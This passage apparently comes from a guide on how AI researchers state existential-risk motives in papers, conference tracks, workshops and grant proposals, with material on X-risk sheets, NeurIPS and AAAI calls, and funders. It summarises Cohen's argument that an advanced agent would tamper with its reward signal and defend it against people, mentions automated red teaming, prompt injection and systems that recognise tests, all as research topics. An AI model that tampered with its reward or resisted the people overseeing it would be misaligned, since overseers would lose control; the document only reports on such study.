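### What completed sheets contain

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in example sheets for five existing papers. One is for a well-known paper on adversarial training, which makes a neural network more robust by training it on inputs altered to fool it. They connect this to existential risk through reward hacking. A powerful system would search for flaws in its goal much as an attacker searches for an image that fools a classifier, so a goal that withstands attackers might withstand the system too.

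The same sheet lists the method's drawbacks. Its box for question 8 is ticked because the method makes training more expensive and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The sheet also includes a caveat that the particular kind of alteration in the paper may not matter for future systems.

Hendrycks and Mazeika didn't write the adversarial training paper, but they wrote its sheet as if they had ("we are building the tools"). A sheet like this can give a reasonable case that the work bears on existential risk, but it isn't evidence that anyone did the work because of that risk, even though the first question is about how the work "is intended" to help.

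Another example, from a paper whose authors included Hendrycks and Mazeika, shows how much depends on self-assessment. The paper tested whether agents behave morally in text adventure games. To run the experiments in reasonable time, the authors sped up a widely used software library, and they acknowledge on the sheet that this contributes to general capabilities research. They still left the box for question 12 unticked, arguing that other tools already gave similar speedups. That argument is fair, but a stricter judge might have ticked the box, and the authors alone decided.

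At least four later papers include their own sheet. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) argues in its sheet that better forecasts could help political leaders make better decisions, which would lower the risk of conflict and so the pressure to turn AI into a weapon. Each step is plausible, but a reader has to accept all of them. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022) presents data for training systems to predict people's emotional responses to videos. Its sheet gives a more direct reason for the work, which is that powerful systems might otherwise maximise a poor substitute for wellbeing, such as watch time.

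The sheet in *HarmBench* (2024) is easier to believe, because the danger it describes is closer to the experiments. HarmBench is a standard test for automated red teaming, in which software searches for prompts that get a model to do something harmful. The paper also introduces a method that uses such prompts to train a model to refuse more reliably.

The sheet first claims that automated red teaming addresses malicious use. It then suggests that the method could also help people control more autonomous systems, and so reduce the risk from rogue AI. Its scenario for large-scale loss of life is an attack by terrorists using a more capable system, and it cites an OpenAI finding that existing systems might mildly increase people's ability to create biological threats. A reviewer who dismisses the risk from rogue AI could still accept the terrorism scenario.

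*A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) makes the weakest claim of the four, "a diffuse reduction in X-risk" from helping other researchers understand the society in which their solutions have to work. Hendrycks and Mazeika allow for indirect effects because accidents in complex systems rarely have a single cause, and they are right that strictly requiring direct effects would exclude useful work. But almost any paper about AI and society could make the same claim, so a completed sheet doesn't by itself show that a paper matters much to existential risk.

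The sheet was partly meant to make discussion of existential risk normal in mainstream machine learning. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that research sets precedents, and that safety concerns "can become normalized" through them. The NeurIPS workshop that offered prize money for such explanations was held the same year.

X-risk sheets seem to have spread little. The four papers appeared over twenty months, and Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote all of them except the multi-level framework. There may be other examples, and *HarmBench* shows that the practice continued into 2024, but the sheets never became a routine part of papers as impact statements did. Filling one in takes time, and an honest answer to question 10 gives reviewers a list of weaknesses they can use against the paper.

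### The companion post

Some arguments for a paper's motivation are too long or too uncertain to include in the paper. Authors can put them in a companion post on a blog or forum. Michael Cohen did this in 2022 with a peer-reviewed paper and a forum essay.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an idealised agent that learns what its goal is from the rewards it receives. In one example, a magic box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. The agent can explain its rewards by the number on the box or by whatever number is in front of the camera. While the camera points at the box, every observation fits both explanations, which is a more abstract form of the filing assistant's problem.

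If the agent can test the two explanations with little effort, it may hold a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. The reward arrives, so the second explanation was right. The agent then has a reason to keep the paper there permanently and to spend a lot of resources protecting it, including from people who want to take it away.

Cohen and his coauthors described the danger differently for different readers. In the abstract, they claim only that the agent has an incentive to interfere with its reward, while in the conclusion they mention "catastrophic consequences". In an article for The Decoder, a technology news site, they wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

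Cohen went furthest in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay he wrote for a prize offered by the philanthropic Future Fund. He says there that six assumptions in the paper imply that a sufficiently advanced agent planning over the long term would cause everyone to die. To estimate the risk, he lists the ways humanity might survive and gives each a probability he considers optimistic.

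| Route to survival | Probability |
|---|---|
| Governments pass and enforce laws against dangerous AI everywhere it matters | 20% |
| Some group stops everyone else without full legal authority, using conventional means or less advanced AI | 15% |
| Such a group does it with a very advanced AI that it has managed to build safely | 13% |
| Hardly anyone is ever careless enough to run a dangerous agent | 3% |
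| The careless do run such agents, but at least one of the six assumptions fails for every one of them | 10% |

The figures add up to 61%, which leaves at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. Adding them assumes that no two routes would work at the same time, and any overlap would lower the chance of survival below 61%.

Cohen told readers the essay was worth their time because the paper was the only peer-reviewed argument that existential catastrophe from AI is likely, and that professional computer scientists had "certified" it "as valid". Several readers objected. One called this misleading and said it made them less willing to read on. That reader thought peer review shows roughly that an author isn't an obvious crank and that the argument would interest people in the field.

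Cohen replied that reviewers make mistakes but aim to accept only valid papers, and he offered to bet on a survey of computer scientists. His critic answered that reviewers rarely have time to check every step, that journals seldom retract papers with known errors, and that authors can keep sending a rejected paper to other journals until one accepts it.

Both have a point about peer review, but their dispute doesn't settle whether 39% is a good estimate. Even a flawless review could only have confirmed that the paper's conclusion follows from its six assumptions. Another reader doubted even that, accepting that advanced agents might interfere with their rewards but not seeing how the rest followed without further assumptions. No reviewer of the paper had assessed the figures in the table. Someone more hopeful about governments might put the first row at 50%, which would lower the estimated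 chance of catastrophe to 9% without any change to the paper.

Cohen changed the title after a reader pointed out that it made the estimates themselves sound peer-reviewed. He also argued in a footnote that there is "enormous value" in having people who can reject an argument examine it before others rely on it. By that standard, his estimate deserves less trust than his paper. Keeping the two separate still helped at least one reader, who planned to cite the paper to people who wouldn't otherwise take the subject seriously.

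The filing team could avoid the objection by saying at the top of its post that the conference reviewed the measurements of misfiling but not the argument connecting them to extinction, which is the authors' own. The team should also wait for the decision before publishing the post, because a post under the authors' names makes an anonymous submission easy to identify.

### The places compared

| Place | Main readers | Do reviewers have to read it? | What the filing team could put there |
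|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Almost everyone, including people deciding whether to review the paper | Yes | The misfiling, with at most a few words on loss of control |
| Introduction | Reviewers and researchers in the field | Yes | Two or three sentences on why competent failure would be worse in a system that could resist correction |
| Discussion | People who finish the paper | Yes | Which parts of the feared failure the tests found, and which they didn't |
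| Impact statement | Reviewers and readers interested in ethics | Depends on the conference | How someone could exploit the habit, and what a fix might prevent |
| Appendix | Specialists | Not at NeurIPS | The full argument, or an X-risk sheet |
| Lay summary | People outside the field | It isn't written for them | What made the team start the work |
| Companion post | People who already follow the subject | No | The team's own estimate of the risk |

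Reviewers may never see an argument that appears only in the appendix or a companion post, so it may do nothing for the paper's significance score. They will all see an argument in the abstract, but there is no room there for evidence. For the filing study, the best place to state the motive is probably in two or three sentences of the introduction, with the longer case in an appendix for reviewers who want to know how a misfiled document could be connected to extinction. If the team has to cut a page, it can move the longer case to a companion post.

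## Choosing a conference, a paper category and a workshop title

If the filing team puts two or three sentences about catastrophe in its introduction, who reads them depends partly on which conference the team chooses and which category it submits under. Conferences describe what they want in calls for papers, and old calls show how the options have changed. They have changed in different directions at NeurIPS and at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which covers the whole of AI.

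### Safety on the NeurIPS list

NeurIPS (2019) listed more than a hundred subject areas, including fairness and privacy but not safety. The next year it created a heading for the social aspects of machine learning, moved fairness and privacy there, and listed "AI Safety" above them. NeurIPS (2020) asked authors to choose one primary area and let them add others, and the program chairs used these choices to find suitable reviewers. NeurIPS (2020) also named AI safety in the call for papers. The chatbot boom can't explain the addition of AI safety, because ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

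Safety then became less prominent. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2022) still lists "AI safety" first among six examples of social aspects. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2023) shortens this to "safety" and lists it fifth, after fairness, interpretability, human-AI interaction and privacy. The topic list in NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) doesn't include safety, and the nearest heading is "Socio-technical aspects of AI". None of these lists contains the word "alignment".

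This may only be a change of format, though it looks like a retreat. The 2026 list gives hardly any examples under its headings, so fairness and privacy have disappeared from it too. The 2023 list also came too early to reflect NeurIPS's reaction to that year's public argument about extinction, since submissions opened on 19 April and the best-known statement on the subject appeared on 30 May.

A paper's subject area can change its odds of getting a hostile reviewer. If one reviewer in ten would mark the paper down for mentioning extinction, the chance of getting at least one such reviewer among three chosen at random is about 27%. If the rate were one in thirty among reviewers who know safety research, the chance would fall to about 10% (1 − (29/30)³). Both rates are invented, but they show why an author might want to submit under a safety heading.

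Without one, the team would have to choose between "Socio-technical aspects of AI" and a heading that fits its method, such as "Generalization and multi-task learning". The first might bring in people who study how AI affects society, some of whom may share Whittaker's low opinion of existential risk. The second should bring in people who can judge the experiment but have never thought about its connection to catastrophe. The second is probably better, since the results are about generalization and the motive takes up only three sentences.

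### AAAI's move from robustness to alignment

AAAI's special tracks have their own chairs and review criteria. In July 2022, AAAI announced one on safe and robust AI for its February 2023 conference. The chairs warned in the *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* (AAAI, 2022) that the shortcomings of AI systems "can result in catastrophic failures". They were referring to systems already used in areas such as medicine and robotics. Their topics included formal verification and anomaly detection, and one of the three chairs came from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The phrase was not an invitation to write about extinction.

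A year later, the chairs kept that sentence. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on Safe, Robust and Responsible AI* widened the track to include fairness, transparency and problems specific to generative AI, such as hallucination and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read).

The larger change came with the conference of early 2025, which opened for submissions in July 2024. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* has eight topics, including scalable oversight and "Superintelligence". The chairs wanted to put these problems "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". In the preface to its proceedings, AAAI (2025) names only two special tracks for that conference, alignment and social impact, so alignment had taken the place of the older safety track. (The new call still used the old track's initials in its paragraph on submission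 limits.)

AAAI (2025) reused the topics and criteria for the next conference, but AAAI (2026) rewrote much of the list for the February 2027 conference.

| Conference | Special track | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Safe and Robust AI | Uncertainty, verification, anomaly detection |
| February 2024 | Safe, Robust and Responsible AI | Fairness, transparency, generative AI |
| February–March 2025 | AI Alignment | Scalable oversight, superintelligence, governance |
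| January 2026 | AI Alignment | None |
| February 2027 | AI Alignment | Automated AI research, systems that recognise tests, effects on society as a whole |

The newest call replaces the heading "Superintelligence" with "Recursive self-improvement and automated AI research." The question under it is bolder than before, although the new heading sounds tamer, or at least more technical. In 2024 the chairs asked how to control systems that may "in some respects" surpass human intelligence, and in 2026 they dropped "in some respects." They also asked how anyone would notice that oversight of AI systems doing AI research was failing.

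AAAI also asked for papers on the new question of what happens to measurement "when systems recognize that they are being tested". Ngo, Chan and Mindermann had based part of their argument on that possibility, and ICML had called their key concerns speculative three years earlier.

The filing study would suit this track. The newest call includes the question of how systems can keep their alignment properties in new environments, which is nearly the team's own problem. Reviewers consider whether a paper addresses something central to building "safe and secure AI systems, aligned with human values", and the team can address this with or without mentioning extinction. They also consider whether the paper engages with earlier alignment research, so the team can signal its motive through citations without stating it. Readers who look up Langosco and colleagues or Shah and colleagues will find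 discussion of human disempowerment.

The track has drawbacks, though. AAAI doesn't transfer papers between it and the main track, so a team that picks the wrong track has to withdraw before the deadline or accept the risk. The main content can fill only seven pages, two fewer than at NeurIPS, and reviewers need not read supplementary material. A long argument about catastrophe would therefore have to displace results or go in the supplement, where it would be largely unread. In 2026, AAAI added a criterion that rewards rigorous measurements, datasets and tools, which helps the filing study but not a purely conceptual paper.

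Authors don't seem to need a catastrophic-risk motivation to get a paper into AAAI's alignment track. In dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026), a catalogue of the conference's papers, the first two entries in that track are on a risk-aware alignment technique for language models and on explainable AI. Neither title hints at catastrophe, but two titles prove very little, and the choice is arbitrary because the catalogue sorts the track by first author.

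### Position papers

A paper that mainly argues for a view needs a different category, such as the NeurIPS position paper track. In that track, NeurIPS accepts support including "arguments from reasoning", experiments and analysis of the literature, and it welcomes methods from other disciplines. It judges significance by whether a paper makes a novel and rigorous contribution to a debate that "is or should be" of interest to its community.

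The words "should be" help authors with an unpopular motive, who can argue that the community is neglecting something important. The criteria also make it harder to reject a paper like Ngo's just for lacking established technical work, which was ICML's complaint. A chair who disliked it would have to fault its reasoning or its novelty. Novelty could be an obstacle, because in 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom was already writing about a machine that turns everything into paperclips, and a paper that only restated Carlsmith's argument would add nothing to the debate.

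The filing study doesn't belong in the position paper track, because NeurIPS keeps that track separate from its others. But the team could present its long argument for the motive as a position paper instead of an appendix or a companion post. The thesis might be that researchers should treat competent failures in office software as early evidence about more capable systems. Reviewers would then judge the link between misfiling and catastrophe on its merits, whereas reviewers of the experimental paper might only object that the link lacks support. The team would have to write two papers, and the position paper could be rejected even if the experimental one is accepted.

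### The rule on AI-written text

Authors who choose the position track also accept a stricter rule on writing with AI than the main track has. NeurIPS (2026) required them to write the final paper substantially themselves. They could use AI in the research, but in the main text only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes. They had to declare how they had used it and attest that they had followed the rule, and reviewers had to promise not to write reviews with AI.

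The chairs' two main reasons were that generated text can read smoothly but misstate what the authors meant, and that reviewers then have to do the checking the authors skipped.

To enforce the rule, the chairs used Pangram, a commercial detector. It divides a paper into windows of text, estimates the probability that each window contains AI-written text, and flags the window if that probability is above 0.75. A paper's score is the share of its windows that Pangram flags. With windows of 250 to 350 words, 273 of 969 submissions (28.2%) scored 100%. The chairs worried that Pangram could flag a long window because of a few generated sentences, so they switched to windows of about 100 words before deciding what to do.

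| Pangram score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Desk rejection | 77 |
| 80% or more | Several solo papers by the same author, at least one above this level, or an author with another desk rejection | Desk rejection | 79 |
| 50% or more | Authors denied using AI or made no declaration | Desk rejection | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Authors had to supply evidence or face desk rejection | 123 |

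The chairs rejected 178 papers outright and questioned another 123, together 31% of submissions. To appeal, authors had to supply a version history showing the paper before AI edits, just after the heaviest ones, and as submitted. They also had to show that the AI had added no substantive content. Authors who plan to use AI, even for polishing, should therefore keep dated drafts from the start.

The chairs tested the detector on text from ten older papers. It flagged none of the permitted uses and also missed every case in which AI had written a fifth of the text or less. If the filing team had a chatbot write only its paragraph on extinction, the detector would almost certainly miss it, but the team would still be breaking the rule and its attestation would be false.

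That paragraph is also a poor one to give to a chatbot. The argument is familiar enough for a chatbot to write fluently, but a small change in wording can commit the authors to a claim they don't hold. For example, a smooth rewrite can lose the distinction Ngo made by changing "will likely" to "could".

The position track is growing, though perhaps more slowly than it appears. The chairs compared 536 papers from 2025 with 971 from 2026, an increase of about 81%. Leaving out papers that scored 100% with the longer windows reduces the increase to about 42%.

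### Workshop titles

Conferences also host workshops, meetings of a day or two with their own organisers and reviewers. The organisers choose the workshop's title before anyone submits a paper, so they decide for every participant how openly to name the risk.

In 2019, NeurIPS hosted a workshop on the different ways people frame the effects of deep learning. The organisers said questions of fairness arose from concerns "similar, but not identical" to those around AI safety. They treated safety as one of several related subjects that needed connecting.

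Other organisers used a single broad term to cover neighbouring topics. The organisers of an ICLR (2022) workshop on socially responsible machine learning invited work on "any aspect of the social responsibility and trustworthiness of machine learning". TSRML (2022), an online workshop that added "trustworthy" to that title, covered "security, privacy, fairness, transparency and ethics issues", for example in healthcare, education and law. The style persists in AAAI's *The 3rd Symposium on AI Trustworthiness and Risk Assessment for Challenged Contexts* (2026), a November event on "trustworthy, safe, and assured AI across the full AI system lifecycle". The filing study could fit under any of these, but the organisers probably didn't have extinction in mind.

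A workshop with a mild title doesn't always have a mild programme. In SafeAI's *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2022), the organisers said they wanted new ideas on "AI safety engineering, ethically aligned design, regulation and standards". SafeAI's *Program* (2023) lists a panel with Song-Chun Zhu and Stuart Russell as the opening and main event. Russell is one of the best-known academics to have brought alignment to mainstream machine learning researchers.

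Two events at NeurIPS 2022 used the label "ML Safety", but the label alone didn't show which one invited discussion of existential risk. The organisers of the ML Safety Workshop offered $50,000 for papers that explained their relevance to existential risk. The hosts of an ML Safety social wrote only that safety and alignment "grow in importance" as systems become more capable and more widely used (NeurIPS, 2022).

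A prize-winning explanation is also weak evidence of why anyone did the research, because a researcher who had never worried about extinction could work out a connection to it in an afternoon and compete for the money. The organisers may not have minded, since they wanted people to think about the connection.

A workshop title can also name a problem. NeurIPS's *Multi-Agent Security Workshop* was named for the security of many interacting AI systems, and its organisers invited people from cyber security, AI safety and AI governance. They accepted four-page papers, including opinion papers. A title like this lets researchers with different motives meet to discuss a problem they all want to solve, without having to agree on how bad the worst outcome would be.

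### What a broad title gains and costs

Workshop organisers have to persuade a conference to give them a room, and a title likely to draw a large audience presumably helps. Such a title also brings in more papers. The fifth SafeAI workshop, in February 2023, received 48 submissions and accepted 28 (58%), 17 as full papers and 11 as posters. Few workshops on extinction alone could have expected that many submissions at the time.

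The drawback is that catastrophic risk may get little attention. SafeAI's organisers divided 28 papers among nine thematic sessions, or about three per session. If a tenth of the papers had dealt with loss of control, they would have filled one session. Someone looking for collaborators on catastrophic risk would have sat through many talks on other subjects, although they might also have met people who knew useful methods and had never heard the argument about catastrophic risk.

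Authors can use a workshop to try out an explicit motivation statement before they submit to a main conference. A broad workshop is a better test than one organised by people who worry about catastrophic risk, because they won't react as a random NeurIPS reviewer would. At SafeAI, reviewers could see who the authors were, so they might have guessed the motive from a name or an employer even without a statement.

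Before submitting to a workshop, the team should check whether it publishes proceedings. In 2023, NeurIPS allowed authors to submit papers they had already presented at workshops, but not papers that had appeared in conference proceedings, a journal or a book. The SafeAI workshop published its papers in a proceedings series, so an author who presented a paper there might have had trouble submitting it to NeurIPS later.

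### From "very fringe" to popular

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article about how safety researchers formed a separate community outside universities, quotes two academics who describe a larger change than the calls do. David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, recalled that until quite recently most academics considered alignment and work on existential risk "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the old attitude to being suspicious of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" that has no trouble attracting students.

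The article also reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors in alignment, rose about twentyfold in three years. This shows that more people want to enter the field, but it doesn't measure whether established professors have changed their minds. If these newcomers publish at the main conferences, though, they will eventually review there as well.

Many safety researchers may not submit to conferences at all. Krueger found in 2023 that those outside universities gave three reasons for avoiding the usual venues: the people they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the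 world". If the people most worried about catastrophe post their results on a forum instead, reviewers at NeurIPS will continue to see few papers that mention it, however popular the field becomes.

For authors at companies, the first obstacle to mentioning catastrophic risk may be their employer. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer anonymously that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. A former OpenAI researcher said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI will be than for discussion of the downsides. Both accounts come from former employees of one company, and its practices may have changed. Still, they are another reason not to assume that peer reviewers are responsible when a paper doesn't mention catastrophic risk.

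The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also funds much AI safety research and so has an interest in the field looking important. But most of the article criticises the field for being closed off, and the attitude Krueger and Saphra describe doesn't flatter it. The greater weakness is that the article relies on two people to represent all of academia. Krueger has also argued for years that the risk is real, so colleagues may have been blunter or more polite with him than with a neutral enquirer.

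The article gives a good reason to seek out reviewers who don't share the worry about catastrophic risk. It quotes a paper about claims that AI systems scheme against their developers. The paper warns that concerned researchers may be "naturally prone to over-interpret" behaviour that looks rogue. A sceptic might ask the filing team whether its assistant is pursuing a wrong goal or just has a bad default setting. The team would be better off hearing that question before publication, even from a reviewer who also dislikes the introduction.

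### Why the calls changed

Four explanations are plausible: the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the extinction statement of May 2023, new funding, and new evidence about how AI systems behave. None explains how safety first got onto the lists, because NeurIPS listed it in 2020 and AAAI announced its first safety track four months before ChatGPT's release.

The available documents best support the new language models as the explanation for what came next. When AAAI's chairs widened their track for 2024, they referred to "the recent explosion of interest in generative AI systems" and listed the problems these systems cause, but did not mention extinction.

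The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs, published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. It was a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent machine learning researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. An author could then use the statement to show a sceptical reviewer that leading members of the reviewer's own field took the risk seriously.

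One suggestive link between the statement and the calls is that Bengio signed the statement and then co-chaired AAAI's first alignment track, with two researchers from Anthropic and two from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. This suggests that AAAI was willing to have someone publicly worried about extinction help decide what counted as alignment research, though he might have co-chaired the track even without the statement.

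The timing can't separate the statement's effect from that of other events that spring. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems on 22 March, and Hinton left Google in early May to warn about the dangers of AI. These events and the statement all fell within eleven weeks, and conferences write their calls only once a year. The statement also provoked opposition. That summer, several prominent critics called talk of extinction a distraction from present harms, so some reviewers who previously had no opinion may have formed a hostile one.

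Money may have helped. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on transformative AI, including universities. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe drily described such incentives for academics who had taken up mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." But foundations also give more when a subject attracts more good applicants, so the growth in grants could be partly a result of the growing interest.

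New evidence best explains the latest changes. AAAI's questions about systems that recognise tests, and about visibility into what companies run internally, seem to be reactions to problems people had met in current systems. They are too specific to have come from a general fear of superintelligence. AAAI's page is dated 20 July 2026, only days after the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack probably had little influence on the wording.

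### Whether the calls accept the extinction claim

Neither AAAI's five calls nor NeurIPS's topic lists mention extinction. AAAI comes closest, with its questions about controlling systems that may surpass human intelligence, but someone can want research on those questions and still think extinction extremely unlikely.

If a call for papers doesn't mention catastrophic risk, that doesn't mean the organisers reject it, since topic lists name research areas and rarely describe the worst outcome in each. The NeurIPS 2026 call invites work on sustainability without mentioning any climate disaster, and nobody would conclude that its organisers doubt such disasters are possible.

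Somewhat surprisingly, the most direct invitation to discuss existential risk came early, from the organisers of the 2022 ML Safety Workshop, who offered their prize before ChatGPT existed. They were a small group inviting people to a meeting about their own concern. A conference that wants thousands of submissions has good reason to choose words that nearly everyone can accept. As the subject moved from workshops into AAAI's main programme, the calls for papers came to mention oversight and self-improvement but not deaths.

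A motivation statement that borrows those words will therefore look familiar to reviewers. If the filing team writes that the failure it describes would be harder to correct in a system that people can't reliably oversee, it can cite AAAI's own list of research topics as evidence that the problem matters, but it will have to make its own argument for any claim that the failure could end in extinction.

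## Writing the motive into a grant application

Conferences word their calls so that nearly anyone in the field can submit, but funders usually want their money to achieve something in particular. Before applicants start writing a proposal, they need to know what reasons for the work the funder would accept.

### What funders ask for

The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* has the most explicit requirement. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has paid PhD students' tuition for five years, plus $40,000 a year at American, British and Canadian universities, to work on "AI existential safety". It accepts analysis of how AI would most probably cause an existential catastrophe, and technical work that could, if successful, help reduce the risk to "extremely low levels". Some of its technical examples are conditional. For instance, research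 on interpreting machine learning systems qualifies only as far as it helps people work out whether a system could cause an existential catastrophe in unfamiliar situations.

The Future of Life Institute also lists work that doesn't automatically qualify, such as keeping self-driving cars from colliding or making AI systems more competent in general. An applicant can include such work as part of "a coherent plan for generalizing and applying" it to minimise existential risk. The filing study would need such a plan. One sentence about extinction in the opening paragraph wouldn't be enough, because the institute wants to know how the work on misfiled documents would help prevent the catastrophe.

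The Future of Life Institute is not taking applications for this programme in the fall of 2026 while it reconsiders it. The last deadline was in November 2025.

Researchers who mention extinction risk to a funder don't have to mention it everywhere. The Future of Life Institute's list of results from its fellows includes papers on content moderation in different countries and on whether language models become free-riders in games about shared resources. A reader couldn't tell from the titles that an existential-risk fellowship was involved, though it may be clearer from the introductions.

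Other funders support similar work under a broader description. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has a focus area called "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", which can include extinction but doesn't have to. Some of its money reaches researchers through other organisations. In *Grantmaking*, the safety research organisation FAR.AI describes using $12 million from Open Philanthropy to support work on "critical AI risks". FAR.AI considers only researchers nominated by experts, so an applicant may depend more on what a nominator thinks of them than on how they word the motive.

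The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models and funds outside research, also has a broad remit. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, the then technology secretary described the institute's subject as "serious AI risks with security implications" (Kyle, 2025).

Some funders describe their programmes mainly in scientific terms. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, chose 27 projects for a $10 million programme on the "safety properties of AI systems" (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*). The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with philanthropic partners in 2023, is harder to classify. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, it aims to "minimize risks" from the most advanced models and to enable independent, standardised evaluations.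 An applicant could read "risks" as including extinction, or write only about evaluation.

| Funder | What it supports | What the filing team would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Research that could greatly reduce existential risk | A plan that leads from misfiling to existential risk |
| Open Philanthropy | Work on potential risks from advanced AI | Why the failure would matter more in advanced systems |
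| UK AI Security Institute, as described by Kyle | Work on serious risks with security implications | How an agent with a wrong goal could threaten security |
| Schmidt Sciences, as described by Adams | Basic science of AI safety | What the study would teach people about training in general |

### A government programme with two stated reasons

Safety organisations mostly rely on donors who worry about advanced AI, because US federal agencies have a "limited appetite for alignment research", according to Transformer. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, made a partial exception in February 2023. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years in partnership with the foundations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Each year, NSF planned to award up to five grants of at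 most $800,000 and up to four of at most $1.5 million.

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million for the programme, a quarter of the announced total, under its heading of potential risks from advanced AI. NSF's call gave a different reason, that AI systems were growing, gaining new abilities and entering "high-stakes settings" such as healthcare, criminal justice and finance. The two published reasons can both be true.

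NSF defined safety broadly enough for both. The definition covered robustness, "resilience to tail-risks" (rare but very bad outcomes), safe generalization to new domains and reliability when people make mistakes. NSF also wanted methods for inspecting a model's internal logic to find behaviour that outside testing would miss. Among the failures that developers must prevent, it listed "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is nearly a definition of goal misgeneralization. The filing team could have copied that phrase into its proposal without changing the study.

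The call never mentions extinction, existential risk, alignment or systems more capable than people. Someone worried about losing control of AI could recognise several of the problems that concern them in it, while an engineer who had never heard of that worry would see a sensible programme on reliability.

NSF was much more demanding about method. Applicants had to define safety precisely, state which assumptions about the environment it depended on, and explain how they would test it. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked the required sections on these points. The larger grants also required an experiment on an actual system. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's argument about AGI would probably have failed these requirements even with every alarming word removed, because it offers no testable guarantee.

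NSF's exclusions would also have mattered to the filing team. NSF ruled out projects that improve safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika do in their X-risk sheet. The team's tests on unrelated office tasks would help with this exclusion too. NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so a proposal about attackers who exploit the assistant's habit would have been out of scope there, though it might interest the AI Security Institute.

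### What the programme paid for

In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. Most concern robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning with safety guarantees, and only two are mainly about generative AI. The Harvard project, "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term", aims to provide mathematical assurance that systems won't stray from their intended behaviour. In the summary of the other, researchers in Los Angeles and Illinois promise to prevent bias and discrimination and to align AI systems with human values. "Long Term" might refer to concern about much more capable systems, but it could equally mean safeguards that last.

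A project at the University of Virginia will look for rare situations in which self-driving software fails, and then improve the software. The project closely resembles the Future of Life Institute's example of work that doesn't automatically count. Yet it was part of a programme that Open Philanthropy supported because of risks from advanced AI.

Open Philanthropy may have been happy with that. NSF asked for general methods, so a technique for finding rare failures in cars might work on other systems, and the programme gave academics a respectable public source of money for safety research. But reviewers tend to score proposals on what the funder asks for. NSF asked for relevance to "state-of-the-art" systems, not to systems that could one day overpower people, so reviewers had no direct way to favour projects on the larger risk. Authors face the same danger when they recast a problem, but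 here it affected a whole programme.

### Who judged the proposals

NSF asks reviewers to consider what applicants want to do and "why they want to do it", so a motivation statement has a recognised place in a proposal. The two main review criteria are the potential to advance knowledge and the potential to benefit society. Reducing the risk of extinction would obviously benefit society, but the applicant has to persuade a programme officer and usually three to ten outside experts, who may doubt that the project could do it.

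Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the reviewing and read the proposals and unattributed reviews, but NSF alone made the decisions. An applicant who saw the foundations' logos on the call and wrote the proposal for their staff would have misjudged the audience.

NSF keeps reviews confidential and sends them only to the applicant, without the reviewers' names, so outsiders can't tell how those reviewers responded to a sentence about extinction. Few applicants or reviewers have given first-hand accounts of how a stated motive affected a grant decision. Accounts of rejected papers are much more common, and there is no grant equivalent of Growiec's published complaints. Applicants have good reason to keep quiet, since they may need money from the same agency next year.

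The list of winners doesn't show whether reviewers turned down proposals that named extinction or whether nobody submitted one. NSF and its two partners could find out by searching the proposals for words such as "existential" and comparing the scores of those that use them with the rest.

### How governments changed their words

Since that call, government agencies in Britain and the United States have moved away from the word "safety". On 14 February, Kyle announced that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, according to his letter to a parliamentary committee (Kyle, 2025). He said the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the same, according to Fortune (2025). But The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government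 agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, so its work changed as well as its name.

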